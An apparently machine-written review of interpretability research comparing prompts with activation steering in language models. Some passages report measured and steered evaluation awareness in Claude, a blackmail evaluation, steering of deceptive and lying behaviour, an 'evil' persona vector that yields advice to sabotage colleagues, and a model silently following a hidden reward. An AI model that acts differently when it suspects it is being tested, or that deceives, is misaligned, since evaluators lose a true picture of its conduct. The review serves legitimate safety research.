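A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response as aware if the explanation of any of those tokens referred to a test. In ordinary coding sessions, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5 percent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never said that it suspected a test.

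Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, a formal multiple-choice question about identifying a compound became an informal message from a chemist who had just made it in the lab. For the activation edit, the researchers subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matched prompt stating that the model was being tested. They added the resulting vectors at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 would have matched the length of an average activation at the middle layer.

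| Change | Evaluations | Measured awareness |
|---|---|---|
| More realistic user prompts | 11 | Lower or equal in all 11 |
| Steering towards awareness, strength 0.1 | 6 | Higher in all 6 |
| Steering away from awareness, strength −0.1 | 6 | Lower in all 6 |

Several of the differences from rewriting were within the noise. Steering gave more consistent results, which held even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two tests of knowledge and reasoning where the model never said it suspected a test. In six of a separate set of nine alignment evaluations, the model showed almost no measured or stated awareness to begin with. In the other three, stronger steering away from awareness steadily reduced both.

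The steering results are also easier to interpret. A rewritten prompt looks less like a benchmark, so NLA explanations may mention tests less often just because they describe the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed their grader to ignore explanations that only described a task's format, and it agreed with human graders on 97 percent of 186 explanations, but it is hard to tell which explanations do only that. Steering largely avoids this problem because it leaves the evaluation prompt unchanged.

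The measure can also miss awareness that is plain from the text. In an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, stated awareness was higher than measured awareness. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the few words that expressed suspicion. But even the explanations for tokens next to those words didn't mention a test.

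Rewriting the prompts and steering both moved measured awareness in the expected direction, but the researchers tested them separately. A mediation test would use the realistic prompts while holding the evaluation-awareness directions at their values under the original prompts. If measured awareness still fell, the rewriting would be working through something else. A complete test would also track the model's behavior, such as whether it blackmails the engineer. Nobody has reported either test.

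Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a direction can affect what a model says when researchers edit activations along it, yet poorly predict what the model says without the edit. They computed a direction for each of six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair had the same task, but one told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The direction separated benchmark questions from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in every model. AUROC is the chance that the measure ranks a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random user request, so guessing gives 0.5.

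The researchers had each model answer each of 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark three times. A judge rated the awareness stated in each answer from 0 (none) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour to the test). At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers scored 0. The direction's value on a question hardly predicted the score, with rank correlations below 0.19 in every model and layer. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was no better than a random direction's.

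Adding the same direction to the activations nevertheless made models generate text about being tested. Steering at the most responsive layer raised the average score by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. The effect was irregular in Qwen3-32B, which returned many empty answers. Steering in the opposite direction did not reliably lower the score, which was already close to zero.

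The weak correlation does not prove that prompts produce stated awareness through a different mechanism. When nearly every answer scores 0, there is little variation for any measure to predict. The edits were also strong, up to the full length of an average activation, so they may have produced states that no prompt would. Heidari and colleagues also cite a warning that probes for evaluation awareness may respond to a prompt's format. They reduced this risk by computing the direction from matched pairs, but the benchmark questions and user requests still differed in topic, style and length.

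### Different paths to the same behaviour

Two prompts can produce the same answer through different parts of a model. For example, a model given Egypt will answer "Cairo" whether the prompt asks for the country's capital or lists worked examples (Japan, Tokyo; Chile, Santiago). In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared the attention heads that models use for these two kinds of prompt across about 50 simple tasks.

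They in effect tested for mediation by inserting activations. For each task, they averaged each head's output at the last token across prompts that the model answered correctly. They then gave the model an uninformative prompt, with either the answers in its worked examples shuffled or its instruction replaced by unrelated text. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. Finally, they summed the average outputs of the 20 most effective heads to get a function vector, and added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model.

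In the best models, function vectors derived from instructions raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction or examples from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. But the 20 most effective attention heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average in models of this size, so the overlap is small but larger than chance. Individual heads also had weaker effects for instructions than for examples, which suggests that the effect of instructions is spread over more of the model.

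Adding both function vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone, as expected if they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well for some models and tests, so part of the gain may come from a stronger edit. Heads found with instructions were fairly useful for building a vector from worked examples, more so than heads found with examples were for building one from instructions. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a common representation, and that longer and more natural tasks might give different results.

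This matters for steering prompts because researchers often find a direction using one kind of text and then write a prompt of another kind. A direction found using worked examples may account for little of the effect of an instruction for the same task, even if both work perfectly.

For deception, there is more sign of a shared path. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) took directions from cases where a model deceived on instruction and from cases where it deceived without one. The researchers then subtracted each direction while the model answered prompts that lead to spontaneous deception. These are the average deception scores at a strength of −1, for directions computed at the last token of the prompt:

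| | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Direction from instructed deception | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Direction from spontaneous deception | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Six random directions | 4.1–10.5 | 44.7–59.9 |

Subtracting the instructed-deception direction reduced spontaneous deception far more than subtracting random directions did, and the answers remained coherent. Some of what an instruction to deceive adds to the activations therefore seems to contribute to deception even when there is no instruction. The choice of tokens mattered, though. When subtracted at the same strength, a direction computed from the answers in cases of spontaneous deception raised the fabrication score to 20.4. The table doesn't show how much instructed deception depends on these directions. Measuring that would require suppressing them while the instruction is present.

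*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) intervened on a model's attention heads while the model was under instruction to lie. Switching off 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced lying to the rate at which the model ordinarily gives false answers by mistake, so the instruction's effect depends on a small part of the model. However, the researchers found these heads by searching for the ones whose removal reduced lying most, not by testing a mechanism identified beforehand. They also set the heads' outputs to zero, which is not the same as restoring their unprompted values.

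Even a steering vector taken from a prompt's activations may not reproduce the prompt's effect. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) used the same texts as system prompts and as the source of steering vectors in four models, then compared how much each method changed the models' risk-taking and their descriptions of themselves. None of the prompts changed behaviour in the opposite of the intended way overall, but four of the steering vectors did, all in a Qwen model. In those cases, the prompt must change behaviour through something the vector leaves out.

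Other researchers have swapped activations between runs with different personas, in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), or between capable and unreliable roles, in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025). Both studies look for the components that carry the difference between two prompts. Neither starts with a concept direction and tests whether a prompt depends on it.

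### Forbidding a concept by naming it

A prompt meant to suppress a concept usually has to name it. An instruction not to mention the Eiffel Tower puts "Eiffel Tower" into the input, where attention can carry it to the answer. Removing the concept direction from the activations avoids this because it adds no text. Psychologists have found a similar problem in people, who tend to think of a white bear when told not to.

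Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained probes to detect concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared prompts that forbade a concept, mentioned it plainly or left it out, and excluded responses in which the model broke the prohibition. At the last token, forbidding a concept raised the probe's estimate by up to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with leaving it out. The difference peaked in the third layer and shrank in deeper layers. After a plain mention, the estimate stayed high throughout the middle and later layers.

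The concept persists when forbidden, but the model seems to represent it less than when the prompt simply mentions it. Averaging over all tokens gives a stronger result, but it is less informative because the average includes the forbidden word itself. The estimate also rose when the prompt forbade the concept by describing it rather than naming it, though a description of a large Arctic mammal naturally suggests a polar bear. All these results come from probes, which show that information is present but not that the model uses it. In Lindsey's "don't think" condition, most Claude models also represented the word above the baseline, but less than when told to think about it.

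Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that models show a rebound, in which a concept becomes more accessible immediately after the instruction to avoid it. Long or meaningful text between the instruction and the answer strengthened the rebound, while repetition helped suppress it. They traced part of the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers that amplify the forbidden word.

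The experiment closest to a mediation test of an instruction also concerns forbidden words. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 questions with one natural answer, such as what the capital of France is, and forbade that answer by name. The model used the forbidden word in 5 percent of samples when the word's original probability was below 0.2, and in 44 percent when it was at least 0.8. Rana counted a question as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word.

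The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27 percent of failures and in 13 percent of successes. In most failures, it lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it. Naming the word plausibly caused the increases, but the experiment did not test this, because every prohibition named the word. Rana suggests indirect wordings such as "Do not mention any cities" but did not test them.

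Attention was a poor explanation for the failures. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures, but it also did so in 93 percent of successes.

For 250 of the questions, Rana kept the prohibition in the prompt but replaced the residual stream at the position where the answer begins with its value from a run without the prohibition. This was done at one layer at a time. These are the average changes in the probability of the forbidden word:

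| Layers | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Less than 0.01 | Less than 0.01 |
| 20–23 | −0.05 to −0.14 | +0.01 to +0.06 |
| 24–25 | −0.14 to −0.15 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| 26 | −0.11 to −0.14 | +0.24 |
| 27 | −0.11 to −0.14 | +0.38 |

Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing the residual stream there restores the original prediction by construction. The 0.38 is therefore the total effect of the prohibition in successes, and replacements at earlier layers show how much of that effect was already present. Replacing the stream at layer 25 or earlier reversed less than a fifth of the effect, and replacing it at layer 26 reversed about 63 percent. Most of the suppression therefore arises in the last two layers, which can still attend to the prohibition in the prompt after an earlier replacement. In failures, the prohibition had raised the word's probability on average in this sample,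 and that increase was already present at layer 24.

Replacing one layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single layer's attention accounts for the effect. The test shows at what depth the prohibition acts in one model on one-word answers, but not whether it acts by lowering the model's representation of "Paris", because the replacement also restores everything else in the residual stream. Testing that would require holding only the direction for "Paris" at its original value and leaving the rest of the prompted activation unchanged.

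## Can either route reproduce the internal states that the other produces?

An activation edit can exactly reproduce the state that a prompt produces if it can add a different vector at every token and layer. But for nearly any edit, no prompt produces exactly the same activations. Some researchers argue that prompts and edits both work by changing how strongly the model believes that a concept applies. Others argue that the two must work differently because their activations never coincide. The evidence on both sides can be correct, because the first view relies on average behaviour and the second on whether vectors are exactly equal.

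### Prompts and edits as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as dividing its belief between a concept, such as a narcissistic persona, and the alternative that the concept does not apply. If p is the model's belief in the concept, its odds are p/(1 − p), and Bayes' rule gives

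odds after the prompt = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the belief before any evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much better the concept explains the prompt than the alternative does. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, in which edits and worked examples each have a term:

log odds = b + kα + gN^q

Here b is the log of the prior odds without an edit, α is the strength of the edit, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The researchers fit b and the constants k, g and q to the model's answers.

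The edit's term is proportional to α because Bigelow and colleagues assume that a linear probe could compute the log odds from the activation h as h·w plus a constant. Adding αv then raises the log odds by α(v·w) whatever the text, so they call this a change in the prior. The examples count as evidence. Each example that fits the concept would raise an ideal reasoner's log odds by the same amount, but each further example raises a language model's log odds by less, so q is below 1.

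Suppose b = −4, k = 2, g = 1 and q = 0.5 (invented numbers). With no edit and no examples, the log odds are −4 and the probability of answering as the persona would is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 2 percent. Sixteen examples add √16 = 4, which raises the log odds to zero and the probability to 50 percent. An edit of strength 1 adds 2, so only four examples, which add √4 = 2, are needed to reach 50 percent.

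| Examples in the prompt | Edit of strength −1 | No edit | Edit of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

The formula thus gives the number of examples in the prompt that would have the same effect as a given change in edit strength. It also predicts abrupt changes, since near the crossover a few more examples or a slightly stronger edit can reverse the model's usual answer.

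Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. They asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and it answered yes or no. The examples were up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would. The edit added a difference-of-means vector at layer 12, where steering worked best. For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples.

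They then fitted the four constants for each persona while leaving out about three neighbouring strengths at a time, and used the fit to predict the results at those strengths. The predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones. The formula did about as well on Gemma-2-9B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation for crossover points was lower, at 0.91.

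These correlations probably overstate the formula's accuracy a little, because most of the left-out strengths lay between strengths used for the fit, and many of the probabilities were close to 1, where prediction is easy. The formula also fails for strong edits. Beyond a limit that differs between personas, the probability drifts back to 50 percent, even after 128 examples of the persona. In another model, phi-4-mini, the steering vectors had no clear effect.

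The fit supports the claim that the two effects add in the log odds. It doesn't show that an edit changes a prior, because the data would fit equally well if the edit counted as a fixed amount of extra evidence. The prompts in these tests contained only worked examples, so the formula has not yet been fitted to a written instruction like "Mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer".

A further test by Bigelow and colleagues hints that the activations are less simple than the formula, and that examples may do more than move them along one fixed direction. The researchers computed steering vectors from activations recorded after one or more examples instead of none. The direction of the vector changed suddenly after the first example, and these vectors had a weaker effect than a vector of the same length computed without examples. The researchers found this counter-intuitive and could not explain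 it.

### Why almost no edit has a matching prompt

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt can produce the activations of an edited model.

A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only countably many prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at each position and layer. Prompts can therefore reach only countably many points in a continuous activation space, and together these points occupy no volume. A random vector added to one of them has probability zero of landing on another.

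Real steering vectors are not random, however. A difference of means comes from the same weights as the activations it changes, so the weights might conceivably make the two line up. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between an edited activation and the activation from some other prompt, as a function of the model's weights Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖h′ − (h + v)‖²

Here h′ is the other prompt's activation. The edit matches that prompt only if g(Θ) = 0.

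With smooth activation functions such as GELU, a transformer is analytic in its weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Averages and differences of activations are then analytic too, and so is g. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, (θ² − 2)² is zero only at √2 and −√2, and a θ drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equaling either value. Mishra and colleagues therefore need only one setting of the weights for which g is not zero, and they construct one for every case. Because there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the set of weights for which g is zero for at least one pair also has probability zero.

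This covers models with random weights. For trained models, the proof relies on an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues. They used the same reasoning to show that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation, and also showed that a finite amount of ordinary training preserves this property.

An edit can still match another prompt's activation at a single token if the added vector v is exactly the difference between the two activations. Mishra and colleagues prove that the edited run's activations then almost surely differ from the other prompt's at the next token.

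The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, and two rounded activations could in principle be identical. Mishra and colleagues do not resolve this case, though a heavily rounded version of Llama gave similar results in their experiments.

### Searching for the missing prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches the target, and repeats this for each later position. This works because an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most 2 million comparisons, even though there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible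 prompts of that length.

The search recovered the original prompts from unedited activations in all three models, but with edited activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. The researchers used only ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, but the failure was clear because no token's activation came close to the edited one.

One of the vectors was for an "evil" persona. When asked how to advise someone who wants to get ahead quickly at work, the unedited Llama model recommended clear goals, strong skills and a good network. With the persona vector added at the middle layer, it advised against wasting time on mediocre people and suggested sabotaging anyone who stood in the way. When Mishra and colleagues replaced each edited activation with the nearest one that a token could produce, they got the original question back word for word, and the model again gave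 ordinary advice. In experiments with a refusal direction, they also found that prompts could produce similar behaviour without similar activations.

The researchers were surprised that the nearest prompt was usually the original, even for strong edits. The geometry helps explain this. The edited activation is ‖v‖ away from the original token's activation, so another token's activation can be nearer only if it differs from the original's partly in the direction of v. Swapping one word of a career question for another probably rarely produces such a difference.

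The search also excludes the prompts most likely to come close to matching, because SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. A steering prompt adds text before the question, which changes the activations of the question's tokens through attention. At the first position there is no earlier text, so the only candidates are the activations of single tokens. Failure there confirms that no prompt of the same length matches, but it is little evidence of how close a longer prompt could come at later positions.

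### Exact equality is a strict test

The theorem applies to weak edits as well as strong ones. Adding a random vector one billionth as long as the activation almost surely yields an activation that no prompt produces, yet the model would answer as before. The lack of an exact match therefore can't explain why an edited model behaves differently from a prompted one.

The distance from an edited activation to the nearest one that a prompt can produce is what matters for behaviour, and the countability of prompts does not determine that distance. Fractions and whole numbers are both countable, and neither set contains √2. The fraction 1.4142 is within 0.00002 of it, while the nearest whole number is 0.41 away. Nobody knows whether the activations that prompts produce are spaced more like fractions or more like whole numbers around a typical edited activation. Mishra and colleagues leave this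 question for future work.

Their theorem also covers only activations, not the model's answers. They write in a caption that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, but their proof does not establish this. An instruction to give ruthless career advice could still produce the same advice as the persona vector without contradicting the theorem.

Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction but argue that prompts and edits cannot be equivalent mechanisms if their activations differ. This is right if equivalence means passing through identical states, but the belief account only requires the activations to give the same log odds, which is a single number. If the log odds are h·w with w = (1, 0), then the activations (2, 0) and (2, 5) are five units apart but give the same log odds, and therefore the same belief. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates,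 so a prompt and an edit could produce activations that agree on the log odds and still differ in 4,095 other dimensions.

The belief account would have more support if it passed a test on the model's internal states. If examples and edits change the same internal quantity, a prompt and an edit that raise the log odds equally should also raise h·w equally. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to the answer probabilities, so its success doesn't show whether h·w rises equally.

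### Matching an added prompt token

Making an edit imitate a prompt is much easier than the reverse, because an edit can add any vector. In the case that Zhu and Zhu studied, adding one vector to an existing token replaces an extra prompt token. The vector gives the existing token the combined attention weight of both tokens and the weighted average of their values.

Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations of the existing token and the prompt token, with attention weights a₁ and a₂. The vector that Zhu and Zhu construct is

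r = s(h₂ − h₁) + cz, where s = a₂/(a₁ + a₂)

The term s(h₂ − h₁) moves the token's value to the weighted average. The direction z changes the attention weight but not the value, so the right number c corrects the weight and makes the match exact. Such a direction usually exists because a head typically compresses an activation of several thousand numbers into a value of about a hundred, which leaves many directions that don't affect the value.

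Suppose a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3. Then s = 0.75, and the edited token's weight has to rise from 1 to 4. An attention weight is the exponential of a score, so the score has to rise by ln 4, or about 1.39. Moving three quarters of the way from h₁ to h₂ raises it by 0.75 × ln 3, or about 0.82. The term cz has to supply the remaining 0.56.

Zhu and Zhu's theorem assumes that the query and the activations of all other tokens are the same in both runs. In a real model, this generally holds at most for the first layer where the runs differ, because the prompt and the edit each change the activations that later layers receive.

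With a fixed context and keys of 128 coordinates, the match stays exact when the query changes in any of 126 or 127 dimensions, but changes in the remaining one or two can break it. A query picked at random almost never avoids those dimensions entirely, so in practice the useful result is a bound on the error:

error ≤ D(2K + R)ρ / (4√n)

D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, K is the distance between the two tokens' keys, R is the length of the edit's change to the key, and n is the number of coordinates in a key. ρ is the distance from the new query to the nearest query with an exact match. With n = 100, K = 6 and R = 8, the bound is 0.5Dρ, so a query at a distance of 0.2 has an error of at most 0.1D. Beyond a distance of 2, the bound is useless because it exceeds D, and the error can never be larger than D.

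Each prompt token can add a dimension in which the query must not change, so a steering prompt of a few hundred tokens may prevent the query from changing at all in an attention head with 128 dimensions.

A layer also has many heads, and an edit to the residual stream affects all of them at once. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads and two-coordinate activations, in which each head can be matched separately but no single vector matches both. One head takes its value from the first coordinate and its attention score from the second, and the other head does the opposite. With the prompt token, both heads output −0.42. Making a coordinate more negative strengthens one head's output but reduces the other head's attention to the token. Matching both outputs would require the coordinates to be equal, but no token with equal coordinates gets either output below −0.28. Errors in different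 heads can sometimes cancel when the layer combines their outputs, but this is not guaranteed.

For OLMo 3 7B, the researchers therefore looked for the vector that best matched all the heads together, using a two-sentence safety instruction as the prompt. This vector pointed partly in the same direction as an ordinary difference-of-means vector for safety at every layer they evaluated. This connects the construction to ordinary steering vectors, but the constructed vector still has to be recomputed for each prompt and context.

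### Editing only the start of an answer

The theory led Zhu and Zhu to ask whether a brief edit could guide a whole answer, as a prompt does. They tested this with a method they call Prefix Steering, which stops editing after the last prompt token or a few tokens later. In four models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, these short edits often kept much of the control that comes from editing every token.

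The layer and strength were chosen for each model and task on 50 separate examples. The strengths ranged from 0.01 to 10 times the length of an average activation. A setting qualified only if the model kept at least 80 percent of its score on a test of general ability. Editing five tokens generally gave more control than editing one but did more damage. On OLMo 3 7B, these short edits were competitive with methods that reduce the strength gradually or adjust it to the model's current state.

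The edits outperformed prompting on refusals and plain-text answers, although the comparison somewhat favoured them. The researchers tuned the layer and strength of each edit but used one fixed prompt of one or two sentences for each task, such as an instruction to respond politely and respectfully.

Making an edit stronger can partly make up for applying it to fewer tokens. Suppose an answer token's attention is split between two edited tokens, with a quarter on the first and three quarters on the second. Editing only the first takes about four times the strength to add the same amount to the head's output. Zhu and Zhu prove that the remaining error is small if the edit barely changes the attention scores. Of the strengths they tried in OLMo 3 7B, the one predicted this way gave the closest match on average.

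Prefix Steering uses ordinary differences of means instead of the constructed vectors, so it doesn't test the matching theorem directly. But its success shows that an edit, like a prompt, can have a lasting effect without being applied throughout the answer. One plausible explanation is that the edited token's keys and values stay in memory, where later tokens can attend to them. Another is that the edit changes the first words of the answer, which then act as ordinary context. For example, a model that has begun with "Sorry" will probably continue with a refusal, whatever activations produced that word.

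Zhu and Zhu's experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to restore the edited token's original keys and values after the model has generated its first few words. If the behaviour continued, the model would be following the text it had already generated, and the edit would have worked by producing opening words that then acted as a prompt.

### Edits that work like different text

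Shih and colleagues provide the best evidence that an approximate match can be enough. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on a puzzle with eight possible states. The model reads a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to keep track of it.

After the model wrote this bit, the researchers edited the activation at that token but left the written token unchanged. They added the difference between the average activations for the bit's two values, restricted to 16 dimensions. If the edit has the same effect as writing the other value, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. It did in 80 percent of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91 percent in another, compared with about 2 percent for random edits in the same number of dimensions. When the researchers changed the next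 move, the model's next state usually changed to match, so the edit had not simply forced a particular answer.

Mishra and colleagues' theorem implies that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the edited activation. The model still mostly treated that activation as it would have treated the other bit. However, training had taught the model to store the state at a known token, and a concept such as sycophancy may have no such location.

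Shih and colleagues also steered the same puzzle model with a function vector, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads. This gave the intended next state in 64 percent of new cases, not far below the 80 percent for the targeted edit. The answers alone would not have revealed how much the two edits differed. The function vector's change was more than twice as large, and its median cosine similarity with the targeted edit was only 0.25.

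Shih and colleagues found that on ordinary word tasks, such as translation and changing verb tenses, the steering vectors that worked were far larger than the change a prompt makes. In a follow-up on four such tasks, they added the vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it early removed the task-specific effect, so the edit had not quickly moved the model into a state that could sustain the task without the vector. One might expect it to have done so if it had recreated the effect of a prompt.

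The two routes are thus exactly equivalent only when the edit is built for a particular case, such as an edit for one head and one query, or one with a separate vector for every token and layer. Reusable edits may come close to the states that text produces, as the edited puzzle bit and the edits trained to imitate prompts in *Steer Like the LLM* do. For the belief formula, Prefix Steering and function vectors, the evidence so far supports only similar behaviour.

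## Can a written edit be turned into an activation edit?

Yes, a trained network can convert a written description of a change into a vector to add to the activations. In one method, a researcher edits an NLA's explanation of an activation, and the NLA rebuilds the activation from the old text and the new one. In another, a network converts an instruction directly into a vector. Both methods have changed behaviour as intended, but an ordinary prompt is still hard to outperform, and the vectors don't always have the effects their texts suggest.

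### Editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steer with an NLA as follows. The verbalizer describes the activation h at one token, and the researcher changes some of the words. The reconstructor, R, then turns both versions into activations, and their difference is the direction of the edit:

Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The added vector is therefore always α times as long as the activation, however large or small Δ was.

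Using the difference matters because the reconstructor only approximates h. Suppose h = (6, 8), which has length 10 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor works with vectors of length one, and rebuilds (0.8, 0.6) from the original explanation and (0.8, −0.6) from the edited one. The first coordinate is wrong by the same amount in both, so the error cancels in Δ = (0, −1.2). With α = 0.5, the edit gives (6, 8) + 5 × (0, −1) = (6, 3). Replacing h with the edited reconstruction, scaled back to length 10, would give (8, −6), which also changes the unrelated first coordinate.

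In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with one ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, and added the resulting vector only at the line break.

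This worked about half the time. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", but some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be poorly reconstructed. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer therefore probably explains part of the difference.

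The rhyme is weak evidence that the explanation had captured a plan, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

### From reward to penalty

A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Without the code, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward for even numbers did appear in NLA explanations, however.

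The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of the token that closes the code. They averaged the vectors from five such explanations, added the average at that token, and repeated this ten times with new explanations. Odd answers became much more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

The edit contains no odd number and no request for one, so if the vector works as described, the model has to combine the new information about the reward with the user's request to make a different choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore conclude that the explanation had captured what the model believed about the situation before it chose a number.

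Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice but not that it must be a belief. The vector may convey the content of the edit to the model, much as a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised would. The activation could then be a belief, a representation of the task instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

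Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that the vector merely erases the information about the reward. The model gives odd numbers when there is no reward, so this would restore them too. The random vector controls for general disruption but not for this. Asking for an even number instead would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that believes there is a penalty should shift towards odd numbers, while one that has only lost the information about the reward should still give even ones.

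The result is also fragile. How often the unedited model gave even numbers depended heavily on the size of the reward, and the experiment did not seem to replicate when the researchers tried it through Anthropic's public interface.

### VERS: one edit for a whole solution

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tests whether edited explanations can change how a model reasons over thousands of tokens. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and they often stop to check work that is already correct. VERS, short for "Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer", tries to reduce this checking in Qwen3-1.7B. It uses an NLA that Vitenko trained for layer 20 of the model's 28 layers.

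The vector comes from one correct solution to a competition problem. In that solution, 35 paragraphs open with a sign of doubt, such as "Wait" or "But". At the paragraph break just before each one, the verbalizer explains the activation, and the last paragraph of its explanation predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaces only that last paragraph, using a fixed template that predicts a new sentence such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows."

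The reconstructor turns each pair of explanations into a difference:

δᵢ = R(edited explanation i) − R(original explanation i)

Vitenko scales the 35 differences to length one, averages them, and scales the average to length one again. The result is a fixed direction N. While the model reasons about a new problem, the edit is

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. With α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation itself. Neither half of the NLA runs at this stage, and the edit applies whether or not the model was about to express doubt.

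Before averaging anything, Vitenko tested whether single edits did what their texts described. The test used a strength of only 0.25 and a second template that predicts a sentence like "Wait, let me double-check that." These are the percentages of continuations in which the next paragraph began with doubt:

| Where the edit was made | No edit | Random vector | "Continue" template | "Doubt" template |
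|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Before a "Wait" paragraph | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Each template moved the model in the direction its text described, unless the model was already as far in that direction as it could go. This match between text and effect holds only for weak edits, because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. The full method uses four times the strength of these weak edits.

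### Fewer tokens, and a prompt that does nearly as well

Vitenko compared N with two alternatives. The first, built without any text, is the difference between the mean activations before ordinary paragraphs and before "Wait" paragraphs in 297 correct solutions. The second is the prompt "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." The table gives the reduction in tokens and the change in accuracy in percentage points. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder competition-style problems.

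| Method | GSM8K, all 1,319 questions | GSM8K, 997 easy questions | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERS | 45.8%, −0.82 | 42.9%, −0.78 | 31.3%, −3.05 |
| Difference of means | Not tested | 26.8%, −0.30 | 20.1%, −1.45 |
| Request for brevity | 34.9%, −0.09 | 37.0%, −0.55 | 23.9%, −1.75 |

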